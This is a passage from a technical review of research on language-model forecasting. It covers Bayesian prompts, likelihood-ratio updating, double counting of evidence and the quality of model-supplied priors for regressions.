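An upward shift can't fully explain the Bayesian result either. The average forecast rose by only 2.3 points, and adding that much to every forecast would worsen the Brier score by about 0.02 even if none of the events had happened. An upward shift could explain more of the loss from the superforecasters' prompt. Raising every forecast by 7 points, from an average of 43% to 50%, would worsen the score by about 0.018 if a third of the events happened, and by about 0.009 if 40% did.

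Scoring the intermediate numbers would help distinguish these explanations. If the priors were more accurate than the final posteriors, the updates made the forecasts worse. If the first update improved accuracy and later ones reduced it, double counting would be the likely cause.

### Letting a program search for better prompts

Hand-written prompts might just be poor. In 2025, Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, built a program to look for better ones. It drafted 25 prompts with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them on 112 questions, altered and combined the best five, and repeated this until it had tried 100 prompts. Wilson then tested the best prompts on another 230 questions, with recent news articles in the prompt.

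The questions were still open, so Wilson gave each forecast the score it would be expected to get if the Metaculus community's probabilities were correct. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and copying the community scores 38.8. The method gives fast results, but it penalises a model whose forecasts are more accurate than the community's.

The benefit depended on the model. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, the better of the two winning prompts raised the score from −6.4 to 11.7. GPT-4.1 improved from 15.0 to 21.5, but the error bars overlapped. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 20.3 with the original prompt and no more than 18.1 with the new ones. The prompts that won for GPT-4.1 also did worse than the original on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

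The original prompt was a template, but its steps were almost entirely verbal. The model had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and a scenario for each answer, and it gave a probability only at the end. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on opposing teams arguing the case. Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in the name seemed to do worse than the original, but this came from a quick skim of the results, and Wilson advised readers not to rely on it.

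### Newer models and better data

The closest thing to a 2026 replication is an appendix to Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Vivalt gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the plans for economics experiments and asked how large the effects would be. In one variation, Vivalt told the models to consider the relevant literature as a structured reference class (a set of comparable cases), and in another, to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither variation consistently improved accuracy across the models.

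The original prompt already asked for a mean and several quantiles, so the experiment tests the effect of adding structure, not of asking for numbers. It also shows that chance can easily make one prompt look better than another. When Vivalt ran the original prompt a second time, Fable 5's mean squared error fell by 8% and GPT-5.1's rose by 10%. Wilson ran each prompt only once.

Some newer systems have improved forecasts by adding steps, but they also gave the models more information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, split questions into subquestions and improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Pratt and colleagues had found a gain from breaking events into parts. The results probably differ because Bosse and colleagues' system did additional research on the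 web, whereas the earlier models mostly had to estimate the parts from memory.

Training can also lead a model to take numerical steps that no template requires. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on the outcomes of its forecasts. The share of its answers that used an explicit forecasting model, such as an assumption about how volatile a series is, rose from 25% to 96%. Its forecasts also improved, but this doesn't show that the steps caused the improvement.

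The best evidence that a template with probability steps can help comes from Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. They objected that forecasting agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a probability with no visible calculation. Their alternative, AuditForecast, makes an agent with web search work in three stages:

1. It chooses a suitable quantitative model, looks up the inputs and computes a base probability with code.
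2. It lists relevant facts that the base probability doesn't already reflect, and merges or drops those that share a cause.
3. It gives each remaining fact a multiplier, which serves as a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by all of them.

For a question about a share price, the agent usually assumed the price followed a standard probability distribution and estimated the distribution's spread from option prices or past movements. It then calculated how much of the distribution lay in the relevant range. Someone who doubts the resulting prior can check the inputs and repeat the calculation, which isn't possible with a prior that a model recalls from "general knowledge".

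Cao and colleagues tested three models on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, using 831 questions for GPT-5.4. Using AuditForecast instead of an ordinary search agent improved GPT-5.4's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi, another prediction market. Both AuditForecast scores were better than those of the market prices at the time of the forecasts. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also improved, though GPT-5.4-mini gained only 0.001 in one comparison.

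Most of the accuracy came from the calculated base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, it scored 0.098 alone and 0.094 after the multipliers were applied (lower is better). Two specialised time-series models scored 0.124. The multipliers improved the score in every setting, so updating does not in itself harm accuracy when the base probability is sound.

AuditForecast also changes what the agent searches for, so the template may not account for all of the improvement. Cao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each part by removing them one at a time. Removing the check for overlapping facts worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, which fits the double-counting explanation. Letting the agent combine the facts in prose, instead of multiplying the odds, worsened it by about the same amount. But this test covered only 37 events, too few to show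 whether differences that small are real.

They also had another language model review the multipliers for share-price questions, using what had happened by the time each question resolved. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. When the size was wrong, the multiplier was too strong much more often than too weak. The reviewer had hindsight, but this error matches the Bayesian prompt's tendency to make forecasts too bold. Making the update explicit doesn't always help an agent that can search, either. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Bayesian updating with likelihoods estimated by the model was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability directly.

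## What happens when a model's likelihood ratios are put through Bayes' rule?

The Bayesian prompt that made forecasts worse had the model do the whole update. A fairer test of Bayes' rule would have the model estimate only the strength of the evidence and leave the multiplication to software. Murphy (2026) ran such a test in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (also titled *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*) and compared this method with letting the model revise its probability freely.

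### An agent that keeps a record

Murphy built an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools over several steps, and called it the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. It answers yes-or-no questions in up to ten steps, each of which works like this:

1. The model reads the question and everything it has found so far.
2. It chooses one action, such as searching the web, reading a page, fetching a price history or submitting its forecast.
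3. In the same output, it updates a record containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It also explains why the probability changed.
4. Software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model will read next.

Murphy ran the agent five times on each question and averaged the forecasts. Murphy acknowledges that the agent, despite its name, does no Bayesian inference in the technical sense. The model writes a new probability without stating a likelihood or applying a formula.

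One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the model started at 50% and lowered its forecast to 5% after search results suggested that such renamings usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% after learning of the executive order and a new label on Google Maps, and kept it there for seven more steps. Then, while writing its final forecast, it connected two details it had already seen, concluded that the site used static map images that someone would have to edit by hand, and submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time.

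The jump from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, and the drop to 28% implies one of about a fifth. The model never had to write down or justify either figure. The final drop is especially hard to fit into a strict calculation because no new evidence came in, and a formula that multiplies the odds once per search has no step for reinterpreting an earlier result.

The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the average forecast was 57%. So the record doesn't guarantee a stable probability, even when the same model answers the same question.

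### Does the record improve forecasts?

Murphy mainly reports scores on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced because squared probabilities are hard to interpret:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. On ForecastBench, Kučinskas and colleagues report scores of 70.6 for superforecasters and 67.9 for the best AI systems, so a difference of three points is substantial.

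The main test of the record used 400 question-date instances from ForecastBench. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half came from datasets and asked, for example, whether a share price or a temperature would be higher on a later date. Some questions appeared on both forecast dates, so the test had 355 different questions.

Keeping the record raised the index by 3.00 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 1.99 points for Gemini-3-Flash, but did not raise it for GPT-5.4. At these levels, three points correspond to an improvement of about 0.02 in the Brier score. In an earlier round of experiments, removing web search from the Gemini-3.1-Pro agent lowered the index by 4.6 points, so the record helped that model about two-thirds as much as search did.

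The gain doesn't show that writing down a probability helps, because the record also includes written notes, which alone might help a model keep track of long search results. Murphy's printed prompt for the version without a record also omits instructions to start from a base rate and to consider how recent and authoritative each source is. To isolate the effect of the number, a researcher would have to keep the notes and those instructions and remove only the probability.

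### From ratings to likelihood ratios

For the explicit calculation, Murphy replayed recorded searches on 80 of the questions, so that every method received the same evidence in the same order. After each search, Gemini-3-Flash answered two separate prompts. One told it to assume that the answer to the forecasting question was yes and to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the new evidence was of a world where that was true. The other asked for the same rating on the assumption that the answer was no. Software then computed:

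likelihood ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5)

Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.9. The software adds the logarithms of these ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves. A positive log ratio raises the probability of yes and a negative one lowers it.

This procedure comes from *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026). The prompts ask about typicality because a true likelihood would be the probability of getting that exact search result. The results averaged about 7,600 characters, so that probability would be too small for anyone to judge intuitively. The separate prompts are meant to stop the model from deciding on a verdict first and then dividing its ratings between yes and no to match.

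Murphy also asked for the log ratio directly in a single prompt, which is much closer to the likelihood ratio field in the manager's template. The resulting weights were inflated, often had the wrong sign, and did worse than the ratings in every comparison. With the wrong sign, news that makes a late launch more likely would lower the forecast probability of one. Murphy reports these results in one sentence without figures, so the size of the problem is unclear, but they are direct evidence that a model can fill in a likelihood ratio with a number that doesn't reflect the evidence.

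Ratings are easier for a model to give, but the formula that converts them is partly arbitrary. The added 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio and limits the ratio to 21. It also affects the other ratios. Ratings of 1 and 0 give a ratio of 3, but they would have given 11 if Murphy had added 0.1 instead.

Typicality ratings can also miss strong evidence when it is rare. Suppose the police arrest the chief executive at 1% of companies that ship late and 0.1% of companies that ship on time. The true ratio is 10. But an arrest isn't typical of either group, so a model could reasonably rate it 0 for both, which gives a ratio of 1. Murphy therefore describes the ratings as substitutes for likelihoods.

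### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting can spoil a forecast even if each ratio is accurate on its own, and it may have hurt the Bayesian prompt. In the software launch example, the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Three pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 4, together multiply those odds by 64. The result is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

That is the right answer if the evidence is three independent facts, such as the engineer's resignation, a failed security test and a supplier's bankruptcy, but not if it is three news articles about the resignation, two of them rewrites of the first. Bayes' rule accounts for this by requiring each new ratio to take the earlier evidence as given. Once the first article exists, a rewrite is about equally likely whether the launch will be late or on time, so its ratio is about 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. Giving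 each article a ratio of 4 counts the same evidence three times.

Search agents often have this problem because several searches on one question tend to return related material. In one of Murphy's examples, about the share price of the energy company NextEra, the agent's notes listed a rising trend since August as evidence for an increase. They listed a trend analysis and a flat or falling price in late October as evidence against it. All three items came from the same price history.

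One remedy is tempering, which weakens every ratio by raising it to a power:

posterior odds = prior odds × (ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …)^α

An exponent α of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and an exponent of 0 gives the evidence no effect. Murphy took the idea from *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026). With an exponent of 0.35, each ratio of 4 counts as about 1.6. The three ratios together multiply the odds by 64^0.35, or about 4.3, and the probability is about 52% instead of 94%. Because 0.35 is close to one third, three copies of the same article have about the same effect as one article should.

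Tempering applies the same exponent however much the evidence overlaps, so it can correct too much or too little. If the three facts were independent, 52% would be far too low. If the agent found ten copies of the article, the tempered probability would still reach 97%.

### How the explicit calculation scored

A more precise remedy is to give the model the information the agent already has before it rates a new search result. Murphy tried several versions. Some gave the model the agent's notes with the running probability removed. Others gave it earlier search results, and the last three replaced the text of each result with a short summary. The table gives each version's score with the exponent that worked best for it.

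| What the model saw when rating the evidence | Best exponent | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings: the starting probability, never updated | – | 63.08 |
| The new search result | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| The result and the search query | 0.05 | 63.13 |
| The result, query and agent's notes | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| The result, query and all earlier results | 0 | 63.08 |
| The result, query, notes and all earlier results | 0.20 | 64.29 |
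| A summary of the result, with the query and notes | 0.35 | 65.13 |
| A summary, with the query and earlier summaries | 0.20 | 65.18 |
| A summary, with the query, notes and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 |
| No ratings: the model revised its probability freely | – | 70.38 |

When the model rated each result on its own, the ratios were almost worthless. They worked best with an exponent of 0.05, which turns a ratio of 4 into 1.07 and so nearly ignores it. The notes made the ratios more useful, as we would expect if double counting had been part of the problem. Showing the model all the earlier raw results did not help, perhaps because there was too much text to take in. Summaries of those results worked better.

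Even the best explicit calculation improved on the starting probabilities only about two-fifths as much as the free update did. The starting probabilities had a Brier score of 0.136, the best explicit calculation 0.117 and the free update 0.088, where lower is better. The explicit calculation was also less well calibrated. The average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the free update.

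Murphy chose each exponent using the same 80 questions that produced the scores. This biases the scores in favor of the explicit versions, so correcting it would probably widen the gap. The best version also used notes from an agent that updated freely, and it's unclear how much they helped. Removing them, with the exponent held at 0.35, worsened the Brier score by 0.0057, but the 95% interval ran from an improvement of 0.012 to a worsening of 0.029. The notes could also contain hints about the answer. Murphy removed the agent's own probability, but the NextEra notes still included an estimate of 0.41 from the trend analysis.

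The free update may also have had the advantage of a stronger model. Gemini-3-Flash gave the ratings, but Murphy does not name the model behind the free update and used the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro for most of the agent experiments. In the earlier round of tests, switching the whole agent from Pro to Flash lowered its score by 2.3 points. If the free update came from Pro, the choice of model might explain about half of its 4.65-point lead.

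The starting probabilities may matter even more. The explicit calculation started from the market price where there was one and from 50% elsewhere. Dataset questions usually had three dates with known outcomes, and market questions had one. Since these 80 questions had 154 outcomes, about 37 were probably dataset questions. For many of those, 50% is a very poor prior. One set asks whether someone will develop a vaccine for a particular disease within the next few months, and the answer is almost always no.

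A model that updates freely can forecast 1% for such a question immediately. The explicit calculation, with an exponent of 0.35, needs five consecutive searches with the most extreme ratings to get from 50% to 1%. Across the 200 dataset questions in the main test, forecasting the historical frequency for each type of question scored 58.3 on the index, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. If that improvement carried over to these 37 questions, better priors alone would have raised the starting score from 63.08 to about 68.

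The experiment is therefore good evidence against feeding a model's typicality ratings into Bayes' rule with a default prior of 50%, but weaker evidence that the ratios themselves were the main problem. Repeating it with one model throughout and a sensible prior for each question would show whether they were.

### The case for explicit Bayesian agents

Amin argues that systems should ask models for likelihoods because a finished probability hides its prior. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applicants, and the model has learned from online discussions of hiring that about half of candidates are qualified. Amin cites industry estimates that only 5–10% of applicants for software engineering jobs meet the standard. If a résumé has a likelihood ratio of 4, the model's prior of 50% gives an 80% probability that the applicant is qualified, while a prior of 5% gives 17%. If the model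 reports only the ratio, the company can supply its own prior.

Likelihoods also help with deciding whether more information is worth buying. In Amin's figures, rejecting a qualified applicant costs $40,000, interviewing an unqualified one costs $2,500 and a phone screen costs $150. Take an applicant with a 5% chance of being qualified. Rejecting them has an expected cost of $2,000, and interviewing them costs $2,375. Now suppose that 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones would pass a phone screen. Screening first, and interviewing only those who pass, costs:

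- $475 for interviews with unqualified applicants who pass (0.95 × 0.20 × $2,500)
- $400 for qualified applicants who fail (0.05 × 0.20 × $40,000)
- $150 for the screen

The total is $1,025, so the screen is well worth having. But the calculation needs both pass rates in advance, and if the model invented them, the saving is unfounded too. If both rates were really 50%, the company would learn nothing from the screen and waste $150.

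Amin also offers a proof that a system cannot combine a finished probability with new evidence correctly unless it has likelihoods or asks the model again about all the evidence together. Murphy's agent does the latter, because the model's input at every step includes the earlier evidence, so the proof doesn't count against the free update. Amin objects that asking again hides how much each piece of evidence contributed, takes more computation as evidence accumulates and can't predict the value of evidence not yet collected. These are reasons to prefer a visible calculation even if it is no more accurate.

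Amin reports that across 1,000 résumés and five language models, the Bayesian system cut total costs by $294,000, or 34%, compared with the best single model. Amin attributes 51% of the saving to combining several models, 43% to updating in sequence and 20% to gathering more information when the models disagreed. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the effects overlap.

The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. The $40,000 is an estimate of what a company loses by hiring someone who fails in the job, but Amin applies it to rejecting a qualified candidate. With that figure, anyone with more than about a 6% chance of being qualified is worth interviewing. A system that takes costs into account will then easily beat what Amin describes as the common practice of rejecting everyone who scores below a fixed threshold, such as 7 out of 10. Murphy's replay tests Bayes' rule more directly,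 because both methods received the same search results.

AuditForecast's multipliers show that explicit updating can work in forecasting too. But unlike Murphy's calculation, AuditForecast computed its base probability from data and removed overlapping facts before multiplying.

Papamarkou and colleagues make a more cautious proposal. They accept that language models are not reliable Bayesian reasoners and suggest putting the Bayesian calculation in the software that decides which models and tools to use. In their main example, several agents write and check code while the software tracks the probability that the code will pass its tests. The software treats each agent's message as evidence and requests another only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

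The important difference is that Papamarkou and colleagues would estimate the likelihoods from records of past messages and outcomes. They would treat any confidence figure from a language model as a noisy signal that needs correcting against results. They would also give each source its own exponent and lower it if the source proved unreliable. They warn that repeated answers from one model share errors, so multiplying them as if they were independent makes the system overconfident.

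In the launch example, this approach could give the manager's 4 a traceable source. Suppose a company's records show that 20% of its suppliers' launches were late overall, but half of those where the model had flagged a senior departure were late. The flag raises the odds of a late launch from 1:4 to 1:1, so its likelihood ratio is 4. That figure would measure how informative the model's flag is, regardless of any ratio the model might have written.

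Papamarkou and colleagues present no experiments to support this design, and they concede that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit Bayesian layer harms ordinary prompting. Murphy's results don't count against their proposal either, because only the exponent in the explicit calculation was fitted to outcomes. Learning ratios this way also requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which a manager asking about one resignation is unlikely to have.

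## How much knowledge is in the priors that models supply?

A template can have the model supply the prior instead of starting from a default of 50%, as Murphy's explicit calculation often did. If the unknown is a quantity, such as the length of a delay, the model has to give a distribution rather than a single probability, usually by filling in a centre (its best guess) and a spread (how far that guess could be from the truth).

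### How data update a centre and a spread

The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean as its centre and a standard deviation as its spread. About 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean. Combining a Gaussian prior with data means taking a weighted average, in which the weight of each part is its precision, or 1 divided by its squared spread:

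posterior mean = (prior mean × prior precision + data mean × data precision) ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

Suppose the manager wants to know how late a certain kind of software launch runs on average. A model gives a prior with a mean of 6 weeks and a standard deviation of 2. The manager then finds records of four such launches, which were 10 weeks late on average. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 4 weeks, the average of four has a standard error of 4 ÷ √4, or 2 weeks. The prior and the data are equally precise, so the posterior mean is 8 weeks, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

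With the same centre, the posterior mean would be 6.8 weeks if the standard deviation were 1 and 9.2 weeks if it were 4. A standard deviation of 4 gives the model's guess the weight of one real launch, 2 gives it the weight of four, and 1 gives it the weight of sixteen. So a model that writes 1 instead of 2 in the spread field quadruples the weight of its guess.

### How many observations is a model's guess worth?

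Renda and colleagues built the OpenEstimate benchmark to answer this question. It has 178 statistics from three datasets: 43 about jobs from the recruitment site Glassdoor, 61 about company finances from the database Pitchbook and 74 about health from the US survey NHANES. Most are averages for specific groups, such as the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The criteria for each group are combined at random, so the answers are unlikely to appear in any model's training data, but a model can estimate them from related facts.

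For comparison, Renda and colleagues drew five random cases from each group and estimated the statistic from those alone. Most models' average errors were no smaller than the average error of these estimates, and some were significantly larger. Renda and colleagues therefore consider a model's prior about as informative as five samples. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini beat estimates from samples of two sizes, both with its prior alone and with its prior updated on the same sample.

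| Dataset | Prior alone beats 5 cases | Prior alone beats 30 cases | Prior plus 5 cases beats 5 cases | Prior plus 30 cases beats 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |
| Pitchbook | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
| NHANES | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |

Results varied widely by subject around the figure of five samples. By these win rates, o4-mini's guesses were worth fewer than five cases on jobs and between ten and twenty on health. On company finances, the guesses won about half the time whatever the sample size, perhaps because a few huge companies make even a sample of 30 unreliable.

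Even the weak priors for jobs improved the estimates when combined with data. The prior alone was rarely more accurate than an estimate from 30 cases, but adding it to those cases brought the estimate closer to the truth 71% of the time. A mediocre guess can help if its spread is wide enough for the data to outweigh it. The only exception was health with 30 cases, where the prior made no difference.

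The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may know more. The test also gave the models a meaningful description every time, so it doesn't show what they do when they know nothing about the quantity.

### Priors for features without names

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested that case with newer models. They asked the models for priors for a regression, which predicts an outcome, such as a home's sale price, from features such as its floor area and age. Each feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction when that feature rises and the others stay the same. Zou and Liu put everything on a common scale, so a coefficient of 0.5 means a typical-sized increase in the feature raises the prediction by half a typical-sized change in the outcome. Their template required a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient.

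Zou and Liu then repeated the request, replacing the names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and the description of the dataset with a sentence that had no content. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient in every response, on all five datasets where they used it. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems it received, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

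These answers are reasonable because a mean of zero does not commit the model to a direction. It works like an escape value, and both models used it without being told to, but GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in every trial when the field had no escape value. In *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025), Gemini 2.5 similarly gave a flat distribution for a coin's bias when told that nothing was known about the coin. However, the prompt also said that any bias was equally likely, which more or less supplied the answer.

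Zou and Liu then prohibited the default of zero. This is the most direct test of what a model writes when it has no information but must enter a substantive number. They ran this test only on Flash-Lite, so we don't know how Opus would have responded.

Flash-Lite gave almost the same pattern of coefficients for every dataset. The first coefficient was positive in 100% of its responses, the second negative in 94%, the third positive in 95% and the fourth negative in 83%. The sizes started at about 0.20 and shrank down the list. The signs were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. The numbers depended on a feature's position in the list, not on the feature itself, so they were confabulated. They were also stable, so asking again would have given the false impression that the model had a settled view.

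One result complicates this reading. Zou and Liu had set a threshold in advance that, on at least 80% of problems, the forced numbers should be nearly unrelated to the priors Flash-Lite gave when it saw the real names, but this was true on only 56%. They attribute the shortfall to coincidence, since a pattern that begins with a positive number will fit any dataset whose first column happens to be the main positive influence. This explanation is plausible given how regular the pattern was, but they offered it after seeing the results.

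The forced priors also show how invented numbers can look useful. In regressions fitted to 20 cases, they gave better predictions than a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 21 of the 28 problems. They probably did better because their spreads were narrower than 1, which stops estimates from a small sample from becoming too extreme. Their signs can't explain the improvement. Some standard methods do the same without a language model, by starting every coefficient at zero and setting the spread from the data. The forced priors did worse than the best standard prior for each problem on 20 of 26. On a dataset about air quality, they raised the prediction error by 76%.

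### What the models know when they see the names

With real names, the priors contained real information. To rule out memorised data, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York City home sales from May and June 2026, after the models were trained. In regressions fitted to 20 sales, Flash-Lite's priors reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared with 100, which fits the finding that a model's knowledge is worth a modest number of observations.

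The priors also depended on what the features meant. Zou and Liu gave the columns of the New York data neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, in 20 arrangements. In all 20, Flash-Lite's numbers followed the descriptions more closely than the columns. But when the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions moved, the priors hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. Flash-Lite seems to have relied on the names there and largely ignored the descriptions that contradicted them.

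Zou and Liu then gave Flash-Lite three problems that it could work out but not recall: the loss of pressure in a pipe, the speed at which a particle sinks through a fluid, and a company's production costs. The prompt described each situation without giving the formula, and included some irrelevant variables. Flash-Lite got the sign right for every relevant variable and gave the irrelevant ones coefficients of exactly zero. It was less accurate about the sizes of the coefficients. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true values, but correct signs and zeros alone can produce much of such a correlation.

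Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions*, found the same strength in older models. They asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. Whenever the models committed to a direction for an effect, it agreed with the data. For example, they expected men to have a higher risk of heart disease than women, and extra water to weaken concrete.

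The signs aren't always so reliable. On six public datasets that Zou and Liu selected by a rule fixed in advance, between 50% and 88% of Flash-Lite's signs matched those of the regression coefficients. Much of the error seems to come from misunderstanding what belongs in the field. A regression coefficient measures how a variable relates to the outcome with the other variables held fixed, but the models tended to supply the overall relationship. For example, homes with more bedrooms usually sell for more because they are larger, but among homes of the same size, an extra bedroom may add nothing or even lower the price by making the rooms smaller.

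On a diabetes dataset, the priors from Opus and two Gemini models had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with each feature's simple association with the outcome, but only 0.44 to 0.61 with the actual coefficients. Confusing the two accounted for about 95% of the squared error in all three models' priors for California house prices. Zou and Liu tried to correct this by telling Flash-Lite to hold the other features fixed and showing it how the features were related, but its priors still followed the simple associations. These numbers aren't confabulated, since they reflect real associations, but they estimate a slightly different quantity from the one requested, and a reader would see no sign of this in a completed template.

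### Do the priors improve predictions?

Sometimes they do. Zou and Liu extended their rule-based selection to 18 outside problems, again with Flash-Lite and 20 cases for each regression. Compared with the best standard prior for each problem, Flash-Lite's priors:

- improved predictions on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%
- made little difference on eight, ranging from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse
- did harm on four, by 8.8% to 57%

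The largest loss was much bigger than the largest gain. Two of the four harmful cases were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match the process that generated the data, so the names misled the model. Someone who knows where their data came from might avoid that problem. The other two were real datasets about air quality and voting.

Opus's priors also had mixed results. They reduced the error by 3.2% on a partly simulated version of the California data, but their 0.8% improvement on diabetes could have been chance. On breast cancer, they improved predictions, while Flash-Lite's priors made predictions worse. On the real California data, Opus's priors raised the average error by about 25%, but only because of a few extreme cases. Without those cases, Opus's priors did better than any of the standard ones.

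The amount of data matters at least as much as the model. With 20 samples from the concrete dataset, Flash-Lite's priors reduced the error by 4.7%. Riegler and colleagues used the same dataset but fitted their regressions to about 800 samples at a time, and none of their three models' priors improved predictions significantly. With that much data, a prior has little influence, whether it is good or bad.

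### Why asking twenty times doesn't help

Zou and Liu averaged up to 20 of Flash-Lite's responses, but the error didn't shrink. On a scale where zero is a perfect set of coefficients, it went from 1.15 to 1.16 on the partly simulated California data and stayed at 0.72 on the diabetes data. If the responses' errors were independent, averaging 20 of them would make the error about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single response.

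The reason is that the responses had similar errors, so they differed far less from each other than from the truth. Zou and Liu calculated the errors by subtracting the true coefficients, or the best available estimates for real data, from each response. The average correlations between these errors were mostly between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated draws, reworded prompts and models from different companies.

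Rewording the prompt didn't solve this. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) recommends mixing the priors from 100 different descriptions of the same task. Zou and Liu tried a smaller version, with three Flash-Lite responses to each of 20 rewordings. Compared with the original prompt, the error of the combined centre rose from 1.10 to 1.29 on California and from 0.46 to 0.53 on New York, but fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on diabetes.

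Software that treats a model's repeated responses as independent evidence can give them far too much weight. In the launch example, suppose the model answers "6 weeks, standard deviation 2" twenty times. Each answer has the weight of four launches, so together they would have the weight of 80, even though the last nineteen only repeat the first. The four real launches, which averaged 10 weeks late, would then move the estimate only from 6 to 6.2 weeks. When Zou and Liu combined Flash-Lite's responses this way, the resulting 90% ranges contained 76% of the diabetes coefficients with one response and 10% with twenty.

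Other methods of combining responses avoid the false certainty. *AutoElicit* averages the distributions, so adding more of them does not by itself make the result narrower. Huang multiplies them, as Zou and Liu did, but with weights that add up to one, so twenty identical answers count as a single answer. Neither method can correct an error that all the responses share.

Using a different company's model does not guarantee an independent estimate either. The errors of Opus and Flash-Lite had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Part of this correlation came from the confusion about coefficients. When Zou and Liu removed that component from the California errors, the correlations between pairs of models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. They did not compare two large frontier models, and the exact correlations are uncertain because each dataset has only six to ten coefficients.

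Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. Two models' errors on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If the trend with accuracy continues, models will become less useful for checking each other as they improve.

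### The spread is the weaker number

The centre of a prior often has a source that someone can check. When Riegler and colleagues asked Claude Opus for a prior on the effect of sex on heart disease, it gave a coefficient of 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2, on the basis that men typically have twice the risk of women. It set the standard deviation at 0.3, which it described as moderate uncertainty. A reader can look up the doubled risk but has no comparable way to check why moderate uncertainty should be 0.3 and not 0.2 or 0.6.

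ChatGPT gave the same mean and standard deviation. It cited published odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5, which correspond to coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.9, and chose a standard deviation of 0.3 to cover that range with a margin. But a range of published results doesn't show how far a new group of patients might differ from them. The effect in the data was larger than either model's estimate, and Riegler and colleagues judged both priors too narrow. They also note that 46% of the patients had heart disease, far more than in the general population, so some of the mismatch may come from how the patients were selected.

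Their unusually thorough template required detailed justifications, at least two sets of priors and a percentage for the confidence each set deserved. All three models supplied a narrower, "moderately informative" set and a wider, "weakly informative" one, and they always gave the narrower set more confidence, between 60% and 70%. The table shows how far each set was from the data, using a measure that penalises a prior for missing the values the data support and for being needlessly wide. Lower scores are better.

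| Model | Heart disease, narrower | Heart disease, wider | Concrete, narrower | Concrete, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

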